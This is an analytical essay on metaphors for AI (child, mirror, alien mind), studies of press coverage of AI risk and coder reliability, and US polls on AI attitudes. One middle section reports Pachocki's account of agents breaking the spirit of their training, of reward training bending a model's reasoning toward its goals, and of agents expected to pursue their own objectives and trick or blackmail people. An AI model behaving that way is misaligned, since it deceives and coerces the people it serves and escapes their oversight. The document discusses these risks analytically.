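Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google's experimental laboratory X, argues in *Scary Smart* (2021) that AI learns from how people behave, much as children do, so people should set it a good example. Like Vallor, he refers to Superman, but for a different purpose. Gawdat's Superman is an infant with dangerous powers who turned out well because the Kents raised him well.

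Family language does not always imply this claim. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit human culture and eventually replace humans. His prediction depends little on how well humans raise them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, compared AI to a mother and humanity to her baby, reversing the comparison of AI to a child. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only case he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby. He suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI, though he said he did not know how. On this view, humanity's safety depends on what engineers manage to build rather than on the example people set.

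Researchers could test the upbringing claim by training similar models on material of differing moral quality and, most importantly, checking whether the differences persist in unfamiliar situations. Parents hope that a child who learned not to steal sweets will also not steal cars, but children bring a good deal of human nature to that lesson, and an AI system may not.

### AI as an alien mind

Lee summarises Vallor's view as the claim that AI is more like a mirror than an "alien cognizer". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is alien because it is "grown more than designed". Training repeats one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. Researchers then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain, identifying small mechanisms without understanding the whole. Because training differs so much from the process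 that produced human minds, Pachocki argues, nobody can assume that AI holds human principles or applies them to new cases as a person would.

He still wants AI to hold values. In the essay's section "Teaching machines to love", he distinguishes goal alignment, which means an AI tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, which means it acts on good principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflict. He finds a weakness in each of the two main ways laboratories teach value alignment.

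One method rewards a model for behaviour that fits written principles. It works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. In what Pachocki calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, AI agents followed a rule against manipulating people but otherwise broke the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. The other method relies on good examples in text, which is close to Gawdat's idea. Its results can wear off. With hard enough later training on very difficult goals, the model can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

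Both weaknesses count against a simple version of the upbringing claim, but they do not show that teaching is useless. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, makes the alien mind seem stranger by adding that it has no hormones, bodily pain or childhood. None of these details are in the essay, which bases AI's difference from humans on how developers train it.

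Vallor and Pachocki use different metaphors, but both insist that AI is radically unlike a person, though they draw different conclusions from this. Vallor describes an AI tool as "dark inside" and thinks the danger lies in how people use AI and come to see themselves. She wants tighter control of unreliable AI in infrastructure and defence, but in her book she calls the threat from AGI "negligible". Pachocki expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives, and to trick or blackmail people in the process.

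Pachocki's prediction does not require AI to be conscious, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. Vallor also argues that machines without lived experience will remain poor at judgement and interpretation. Pachocki answers that AI does not need to exceed people at everything to be very dangerous, only at enough things. He gives breaking into computer systems as an example of an ability that is becoming superhuman.

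### Imitation and reward

Vallor puts the copying claim most boldly when she writes that AI's algorithms are "mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the unsustainable patterns of the past", a line quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*. Whether that is true depends on how the AI is trained.

A language model first learns by imitation, predicting the next word in a vast quantity of mostly human text. Let *q(x)* be the frequency with which a continuation *x* appears in the data, and *p(x)* the probability that the model gives it. Training minimises

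−Σ q(x) log p(x)

This quantity is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a perfect learner would match the data exactly. Vallor's guarantee is roughly right for this stage, although a model can combine familiar patterns into sentences that nobody has written.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has a different target. The model attempts a task many times, a checker gives each attempt a score *r(x)*, and training maximises the average score:

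Σ p(x) r(x)

This formula does not favour resemblance to human text. If one attempt in a thousand at a hard problem succeeds, perfect imitation would leave that rate unchanged, whereas training with reward can make success the usual result. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the change but does not remove it.

So the guarantee does not cover models trained with reward, including the reasoning models that OpenAI began to release in September 2024, after Vallor's book came out. Physics World reported her view that AI cannot truly innovate or solve new challenges. That view is no longer tenable, since Pachocki describes reasoning models as starting to push the boundaries of science, and the 观察者网 article mentions systems that overturn mathematical conjectures.

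A weaker version of the claim that AI copies people still holds. Reward training starts with a model that already imitates people, and the model can keep a human prejudice wherever the rewards do not penalise it. Researchers could check this by measuring the same bias before and after reward training.

Reward training gives a new basis for the claim that AI mirrors human values, because somebody has to choose the rewards. Pachocki writes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He also believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but the company prioritises automating AI research, including alignment research. These choices reflect OpenAI's priorities and what is easy to measure, and they reveal very little about humanity.

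OpenAI's systems may not even reflect what its own researchers want. Pachocki says he is not recommending a great acceleration of AI research as the right collective course. OpenAI is working towards automating that research anyway, because he and his colleagues see no other way to stay at the frontier. Competing companies can together produce technology that none of them would have chosen alone, and such technology reflects no one's values well.

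### Who is responsible

Each description suggests who should answer for harm that AI causes, and each offers someone else an excuse.

| Description | Who is responsible | Who may escape blame |
|---|---|---|
| AI copies human data | Developers who choose the data, and the society that produced it | Developers who blame history for a product they chose to release |
| AI shows what society values | Society as a whole | The few companies that made the decisions |
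| AI is humanity's child | Everyone whose behaviour AI might learn from | Developers, who decide what AI learns from |
| AI should be a mother to humanity | Researchers and developers | Users and buyers |
| AI is an alien mind | Developers and governments, for Pachocki | Developers, if people blame the machine's nature |

Gawdat's version puts the most responsibility on ordinary users, who have little control over the result. Being kind to a chatbot can change later models only if the company chooses to train on the conversation.

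Describing AI as alien carries the opposite risk, because harm from a system that nobody fully understands can look like nobody's fault. Pachocki does not use the description to excuse laboratories. He thinks they should slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI published his essay alongside another post, quoted by Fortune (2026), which stressed that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

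The Vatican's texts are the most explicit about responsibility. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that only a person can be morally responsible, and quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy to transfer responsibility to a machine. It concedes that complex neural networks make it hard to establish who is at fault, but says responsibility starts with those who develop and manage a system and extends to anyone who relies on its results. Leo's January message says that the heads of online platforms must look beyond profit, developers should be open about their design principles, legislators should protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots, and media companies should label content made by AI.

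## Measuring what the press says about AGI

The broadest recent count found existential risk in about 7% of English-language news articles that reported some harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 3% of all the AI articles collected. None of the studies described below counted the test frame or the mirror frame. Some choices of method can triple a percentage for the same coverage. Anyone who quotes a figure for how often the press calls AGI a test of humanity should therefore be able to say which outlets the researchers searched, which articles they excluded, what rules the coders followed and how well the coders agreed.

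### Choosing outlets and articles

For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a commercial database to search 7.9 million articles for four frames. The articles were published between 2012 and 2020 by 325 sources in the United States. PR Newswire used the frames most, with 671 uses compared with 312 in the New York Times. PR Newswire distributes press releases, so some of what the study counted as media framing was companies describing themselves.

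*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers only outlets on a list of national news sites. It started with 1,218,058 web addresses from January 2022 to October 2024. Restricting the outlets left 163,314, but the software could read only 42,853, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. The final sample covers 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, and 43% of it comes from the United States. It describes free news in English, which may differ from coverage in subscription papers such as the Financial Times.

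The search terms matter just as much. Allaham and his co-authors used 41, including "ChatGPT", "self-driving car" and "virtual reality". A search that wide brings in thousands of articles that are unlikely to mention the fate of humanity, which lowers the percentage for any frame about AGI. A team that searched only for "superintelligence" would get a far higher percentage from the same newspapers.

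Most articles that contain the word "AI" are not about AI. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) downloaded 48,201 articles from 12 newspapers and broadcasters, including some about Air India. They tested four ways of filtering out irrelevant articles against 100 articles that they had labelled by hand. The best method was to have a language model name each article's three central topics and keep the article if AI was one of them. This left 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five.

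Other teams select text by where AI is mentioned. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) kept an article only if its title or first paragraph discussed AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) kept whole articles but analysed only the text within two sentences of a search term, about 84 words out of an average of 789. Both rules can exclude relevant text. The first would drop a report of a papal speech that first discusses AI in its sixth paragraph. The second could miss a closing reflection on humanity's character if the last search term appeared more than two sentences earlier.

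### Deciding what counts as a frame

*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) argues that several published lists of AI "frames" are really lists of topics. Regulation, for example, is a topic, and an article about it may present AI as dangerous, beneficial or dull. The paper adopts four older criteria for a frame: it has recognisable ideas and wording, it is common in journalism, it can be told apart from other frames, and people other than the researcher can see it. The checklist given earlier for the test frame was written with the first and third criteria in mind. A count would have to establish whether the test frame is common in journalism.

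The coding rule that takes the least work is a list of keywords. Imbrie and colleagues counted an article as using the "killer robots" frame if it mentioned AI together with any term on their list. Some terms, such as "autonomous weapons", fit the name. Others were "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "autonomy", so an article about a superintelligence that escapes its makers would count as a story about weapons. Graves-Sandriman searched UK coverage for 235 words and phrases, then checked each hit in context by hand and removed those where the word meant something else. Checking by hand is slower, and it suited a sample of 240 articles on generative AI better than it would suit seven million.

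A category can also be broader than its label suggests. Piper and Pearman sorted the lessons of news stories into "caution" and "innovation". Their caution list includes risk and safety, but also trust, fairness, transparency and justice. An article whose lesson is that companies should be open about their data therefore counts as cautionary, although few readers would find it alarming.

Two papers by one team show how much the definition of a category can change a result. In the 27-country study, existential risk appears in 6.7% of the North American articles that report a harm. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, uses a different list of risks and places 20.0% of the American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes both fears of human extinction and complaints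 that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily, so citing the 20.0% alone could exaggerate the American press's focus on dangerous AI.

### Checking that coders agree

Before trusting a count, researchers have two people code the same articles independently. Suppose two coders read 200 articles, looking for the test frame, with these results:

| | Second coder finds it | Second coder does not |
|---|---|---|
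| **First coder finds it** | 6 | 6 |
| **First coder does not** | 6 | 182 |

The two coders agree on 188 of the 200 articles, or 94%. That rate is easy to reach because each coder found the frame in only 12 articles. Someone who answered "no" for all 200 without reading any would also agree with either coder 94% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Each coder said yes to 12 articles in 200, a rate of 0.06. If both had answered at random at that rate, they would have agreed on yes in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of cases and on no in 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8872. Kappa is the improvement on chance that the coders achieved, divided by the improvement that was possible:

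κ = (0.94 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.47

The coders' agreement was slightly below 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers commonly ask for about 0.8.

Kappa is low mainly because the frame is rare. If the same two coders had looked for a common frame, with both finding it in 94 articles, both rejecting it in 94 and again disagreeing on 12, they would still have agreed on 94% of articles, but kappa would have been 0.88. The 12 disagreements are more serious here because both coders found the frame in only six articles.

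The coders' disagreements also make the count uncertain. The test frame appears in 3% of the sample if a research team accepts only the articles that both coders marked, and in 9% if it accepts those that either coder marked. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Even if the correct count were 12 articles, a random sample of 200 would be compatible with a share of about 3.5% to 10% in the press as a whole.

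Better training helps, but coders who meet a frame once in 30 articles get little practice at recognising it. One solution is to train them on a separate set of articles likely to contain the frame, such as those with "humanity" near "wisdom" or "survive". The team must then use a random sample to estimate the percentage of articles with the frame, since it would be overrepresented in the training set.

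Published agreement scores are usually much higher than 0.47. Vicsek and her co-authors had three graduate students code their articles and report scores mostly above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. In the 27-country study, two authors coded 1,060 harms that a language model had summarised from the news and reached 0.97. That score covers all the categories together, so it doesn't show how well the coders agreed on a rare one. Only 38 of the 1,060 harms were existential, and the coders could have disagreed about several of them without lowering the overall score much.

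Some researchers reject checks of agreement between coders. Anthis coded all 57 of his team's interviews himself, and he and his colleagues argue that requiring agreement can impose the standards of measurement on work that is meant to be interpretation. That is a fair defence of interview research that aims to discover how people think, but it would not justify reporting a percentage without such a check.

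### Coding by language model

Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to read the 42,853 articles in the 27-country sample, which would take one person about two years of full-time work at five minutes an article. The model first picked out articles that described an effect of AI. It then summarised each negative effect in one sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries of harms from 16,312 articles. Finally, it assigned each harm to a category.

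The researchers tested the last step against their own coding of the 1,060 harms. For existential risk, GPT-4o found 95% of the cases the humans had found (a recall of 0.95), and the humans agreed with 75% of the cases it marked (a precision of 0.75). With 38 true cases, these figures imply that the model missed two and marked about 48 harms as existential, of which 36 were right. It therefore overcounted by about a quarter. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, existential risk appeared in closer to 6% of the articles than 7%, although 38 cases are too few to be sure.

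An error rate that is tolerable for existential risk could greatly inflate a count of something rarer. GPT-4o wrongly marked about 12 of the 1,022 harms that were not existential, or 1.2%. If a model coded the test frame with the same error rates, and the frame occurred in 50 of 10,000 passages, the model would find about 47 of the 50. It would also wrongly mark about 117 of the other 9,950. The researchers would then report 164 cases, more than three times the true number, and most of them would be wrong. People could correct this by reading every passage the model marks, which is feasible for 164 passages.

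The instructions given to the model can also contain mistakes. The prompt printed in the 27-country paper defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, repeating almost word for word the definition of the category above it. The test results suggest that the model used the category's name rather than its definition, or that the mistake is only in the printed version. A human coder would have asked what the definition was meant to be.

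Different models also classify the same articles differently. Piper and Pearman gave every article to both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In their statistical model, the odds of finding a cautionary lesson were about half as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini. This difference is roughly as large as the one they found between North American and Indian news. They used eight versions of the prompt and checked each model's results separately, and North America still came out as more cautionary in both. A study with one model and one prompt could not have detected the problem. Running the model twice would not help much, because it could repeat the same mistake.

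### How common existential risk is

The 27-country study measured six types of risk among the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm. An article could count under several.

| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
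| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The researchers had 12 risk categories but dropped those that GPT-4o coded badly, including the concentration of power, so the ranking leaves out risks that could not be coded reliably. The 7.2% for existential risk corresponds to about 1,180 articles, which is about 2.8% of all 42,853 when those that reported no harm are included. Writers who quote 7.2% as a share of "AI coverage" are using the wrong denominator.

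The share varied less between regions than one might expect. It was 9.0% in Europe and in the Middle East, 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focuses more on present, tangible harms than on what public figures say about superintelligence. Their numbers support this for the period as a whole. But an average over almost three years could hide a burst of articles about extinction in the spring of 2023, when company leaders and scientists signed public warnings.

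Vicsek and colleagues analysed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" were almost absent, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. A few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass unemployment. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work very well.

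Older research gives some idea of the longer trend. According to Anthis and colleagues, Fast and Horvitz (2017) found growing concern about losing control of AI in 30 years of New York Times coverage, as well as hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare. Imbrie and colleagues at CSET found that only 2.6% of 125,567 articles mentioning AI used any of their four frames. The most common was competition between countries or companies (1,702 uses), followed by jobs lost to AI (688), an economic gold rush (670) and killer robots (480). The killer robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active, and was the rarest of the four by 2020. Piper and Pearman cite a study of coverage around the launch of ChatGPT, by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), as evidence that AI news was becoming more negative.

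### Caution in North American news

Piper and Pearman compared North America with China, India and the Middle East, using articles from January 2022 to September 2024. Their full sample of 12,924 articles includes the 8,924 about AI and 4,000 comparison articles that mentioned AI only in passing or by accident. They asked the language models for a one-sentence moral of each story and reduced it to keywords. North American stories yielded more keywords such as "skepticism", "greed" and "exploitation", and fewer such as "prosperity" and "cooperation".

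North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from elsewhere. Piper and Pearman suspected that North American journalists are gloomier in general. When they compared only articles with the same sentiment (negative, neutral or positive), the gap shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out one newspaper at a time.

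The shrinkage may reflect either general gloom in the news or the way the study measured sentiment. Under the prompts printed in the paper, the models had to judge whether the story represented *AI* positively or negatively. A newspaper especially worried about AI would represent it negatively and also draw cautionary lessons from it, so holding sentiment constant could remove some of the concern the study set out to measure. The comparison articles are better evidence for general gloom. In North America, the predicted share of negative articles was slightly lower among those about AI (33.1%) than among the others (40.8%). In the other regions, between 13% and 15% of the AI articles were negative.

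The choice of newspapers probably matters as well. The Chinese sample is the South China Morning Post and the state-run China Daily, while the North American sample is four independent papers, so part of the difference may reflect what journalists are free to criticise. Even in the most cautious region, two-thirds of articles were not negative.

### Left and right

In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mention existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles that report a harm compared with 6.8%. The study classifies outlets using ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania is 23.1%, the highest anywhere, but it is based on so few articles that a difference of two or three could change it considerably.

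The six-country study looked more closely at 7,893 American articles. Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets both covered the safety and failures of AI systems, but right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might "annihilate humankind" or escape control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots that are unreliable or easily misled. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 36.7% of left-leaning articles and 25.7% of right-leaning ones.

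Surprisingly, discrimination appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning articles but only 24.9% of left-leaning ones. The two sides reported different kinds of discrimination, which explains the gap. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman arrested after a facial recognition error. A coder who recorded only "discrimination" would have wrongly concluded that the two sides shared a concern.

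Since right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, their greater interest in extinction adds little to the national total.

### Slowing down or speeding up

Public figures often present the debate over whether to slow AI down as a test of humanity's wisdom. Anthis and colleagues studied that debate using the largest collection of texts of any of these projects, with 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified accounts on Twitter, now X, up to April 2023. They also interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, including 13 who took part both times.

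Their software represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, placing words used in similar ways close together. It then groups the words into clusters, which the researchers name. They labelled one Twitter cluster "existential risk"; its nearest words included "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest equivalent in the newspapers centred on campaigns, and its nearest words included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". The researchers used these clusters as prompts for the interviews and concluded that people argue about three main questions: how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a colleague, and whether to slow it down or speed it up.

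The interviews make the last debate more concrete. People who raised moral questions tended to talk about either benefits or dangers, seldom both. An Indian data scientist compared AI companies with the British traders who bought cheap cotton in India and sold the finished cloth back. Another man said he stopped listening when anyone used the word "catastrophic". These responses suggest how professionals react to grand language, but they come from volunteers whom Anthis recruited through LinkedIn. The study is evidence that the debate exists and has a recognisable vocabulary. It does not support the claim that the press leans one way, because it does not count how many newspaper articles favoured slowing down.

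### Hype or panic?

Critics accuse journalists both of promoting AI for the industry and of frightening people about it. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, made the first criticism in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cited the institute's study of the UK press in 2018, in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cited a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations of AI.

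In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that press coverage of AI emphasises fear. Her examples include a June 2023 Time cover with the words "The end of humanity". She argues that reporters quote such warnings without explaining who funds the organisations behind them. Her main statistic is from a study of UK headlines in early 2023, which found that only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.

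That 13% is weaker evidence of panic than it seems, because the headlines that weren't positive may include neutral ones and ones about cheating in exams. According to Nielsen, the same study found that headlines varied between promises to solve social problems and warnings of danger, so the coverage was not uniformly panicked.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study of ten European and American newspapers, found that headlines about AI became more negative after ChatGPT's launch. It compared headlines from the six months before the launch with those from the six months after, 1,682 in all. The number of AI headlines rose fivefold, positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%. The study's index of "AI anxiety" rose by 11%. This increase came entirely from regional papers such as the Manchester Evening News, where the index rose by 61%, while it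 fell by 7% in national papers such as Le Monde.

The index should carry less weight than the sentiment figures. The researchers began with 14 features of headlines, including whether AI was the grammatical subject and whether the headline asked a question, and kept nine. These are signs of a breathless style, and "Will ChatGPT plan your wedding?" has several. The nine features are also not very consistent with one another. Their reliability score was 0.59, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually want.

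Vicsek and colleagues tested the complaint about hype most directly. Most of the 208 articles they studied from 2021–22 contained neither grand promises nor disappointment, and disappointment was more common than grand promises. Yet more articles stressed benefits (46%) than drawbacks (37%). In the Wall Street Journal, 58% stressed benefits and 27% drawbacks, while in the Washington Post 29% stressed benefits and 50% drawbacks.

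The choice of sources made an even bigger difference. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Journalists may, however, choose sources to suit a story they have already decided to write. Activists appeared in just eight articles.

So the complaint about hype is right about who supplies the news but mostly wrong about its tone, at least in these three newspapers in that year. Readers got the industry's view of useful products more often than its prophecies. Vicsek and her co-authors think that "doomsday hype", which combines extravagant claims for AI's abilities with predictions of catastrophe, grew after ChatGPT, but their sample ends five months too early to show it.

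The complaint about panic does not describe the typical article. Existential risk came up in about one in 14 articles that reported a harm, far behind jobs, politics and privacy. The complaint may better describe what people read. Weiss-Blatt reports that a Guardian journalist said his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its best-case companion. If articles on existential risk always drew five times the audience of others, they would account for 28% of the reading. One pair of articles is too little evidence to assume that, but content analysis gives every article equal weight, however many people read it.

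Both complaints can apply to the same article, which can frighten readers and still leave them thinking that nobody could stop the large technology companies. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research on the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. It reports that all three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change while treating its arrival as unavoidable. João Magalhães, who did the research with Rik Smit, says that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of those companies.

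### The test and mirror frames remain uncounted

The work of Magalhães and Smit comes closest to the test frame, because one of the frame's four parts is a trial that humanity cannot avoid. But inevitability alone is not enough to identify the frame, since articles about self-checkout tills also treat the tills as inevitable. None of these studies coded whether a passage presented humanity's future as depending on its maturity, wisdom or character.

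Counts of existential risk are therefore only a proxy for the test frame. They include many warnings that don't present AGI as a test, such as Garrett's appeal for regulation. They also exclude passages in which failing the test means something short of catastrophe, such as a loss of dignity. Most passages that use the test frame include ruin as one of the two outcomes, so the existential-risk figure is probably closer to an upper limit than an estimate. On that reasoning, the test frame appeared in fewer than 3% of AI articles in 2022–24, and perhaps far fewer.

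The mirror frame doesn't have even a rough proxy. In the 27-country study, 13% of the articles that reported a harm mentioned discrimination or bias, and such articles would often include the claim that AI copies human prejudice. But most reports of a biased hiring program don't describe the program as a reflection of humanity, and the 13% would not include articles that use the mirror frame to make a point about parenting or prayer.

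All the samples also end before 2025:

| Study | News examined | Sample ends | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues | 125,567 articles mentioning AI | 2020 | Keywords |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US dailies | June 2022 | Three students |
| *An Alien in the Newsroom* | 1,682 headlines in ten papers | May 2023 | Software, with some coding by hand |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 articles | June 2024 | Word clusters |
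| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 AI articles and 4,000 others | September 2024 | Two language models |
| Allaham and colleagues (27 countries) | 42,853 articles | October 2024 | One language model, tested against two people |

Vicsek's study appeared in January 2026, the same month as Amodei's essay, but it covers newspaper articles from before ChatGPT existed. No sample in the table includes coverage of that essay, Leo XIV's encyclical or the 2026 claims that AGI had arrived. The press may well discuss AGI much more often now, but these studies cannot show whether it does.

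Reliably estimating how common the test frame is would require a larger sample than most of these teams coded by hand. If the frame occurs in 1% of AI articles, a sample of 200 would contain about two examples. Estimating the share to within half a percentage point would require about 1,500 randomly chosen articles, each read by two people who had agreed beforehand how to code cases like Garrett's.

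## Reading general polls on AI in the United States

Few news articles about AI mention extinction, but most Americans say they are concerned about it when pollsters ask. In September 2026, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In other polls that year, majorities said that AI was developing too fast and that the government was doing too little to regulate it. None of the pollsters asked whether AI is a test of humanity or a mirror, so their results are evidence only of the worry behind such language. The percentages also depend heavily on the wording of the question and the answers offered.

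### What pollsters asked in 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls for the website Our World in Data. All five used random samples, and in all of them negative answers outnumbered positive ones. The questions were quite different, though:

- The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre asked what "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over the next ten years. The results are in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).
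- Quinnipiac's March poll, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether AI would do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, or more harm than good.
- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a joint project with Bentley University, asked about harm and good too, but let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both.
- Pew Research Center asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" left people mainly excited, mainly concerned or equally both.

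| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Quinnipiac found that a third of Americans are positive about AI, while Gallup found that fewer than one in ten are. Most of the difference probably comes from the middle answer, which attracts people who would lean one way if they had to choose. The fifth poll in Roser's comparison, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post, surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. Its scale had strong answers at each end, and 17% thought AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% thought it "extremely good".

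The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Another 27% chose "about right", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Roughly half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

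Respondents could call all of these goals important, so the figure for human control does not show what they would give up for it. Quinnipiac asked about a trade-off in its September poll, and 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% answered "too little".

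### Why different pollsters' numbers do not make a trend

In early 2026, 49% of respondents to an Annenberg survey opposed new data centres in their area, while 65% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll opposed one in their community. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 16 points in a few weeks, and the surveys used different methods. Annenberg let respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed the construction, and 30% did, whereas only 11% of Quinnipiac's respondents took no side. Quinnipiac also uses live telephone interviewers, while most of Annenberg's respondents answer online, and people sometimes answer an interviewer differently from an online questionnaire.

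Combining two pollsters' numbers can even make a trend appear to reverse. Both Quinnipiac and Gallup found a growing share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and Gallup's rose from 31% to 39% over the year to May 2026. Comparing Quinnipiac's 44% with Gallup's later 39% would wrongly suggest that Americans had warmed to AI.

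Similar figures can also mislead when polls differ in how many people give no opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, close to AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", and among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too quickly" was 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's. These two polls therefore cannot show whether opinion changed between February and September. Pew has since surveyed 5,273 adults, on 12–18 October, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast.

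### Trends in repeated questions

Pew's question about concern and excitement has the longest run.

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

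The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they do, so December 2022 is the safer starting point. With either starting point, almost all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the December survey, and the first well-known public warnings of extinction followed in the spring. These surveys cannot separate the effects of ChatGPT, the warnings, and the news coverage of either.

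On this question, concern has barely moved since 2023. The more negative mood that Pew reports for 2026 shows up in other questions, including ones about the environment, schools and jobs. The share of Pew's respondents who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

In Gallup's polls, by contrast, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. An account that starts in 2025 can therefore show a sharp turn against AI, even though the 2026 share is almost the same as in 2023.

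In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026. Between the first two polls, the share expecting more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the increase in expected harm may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

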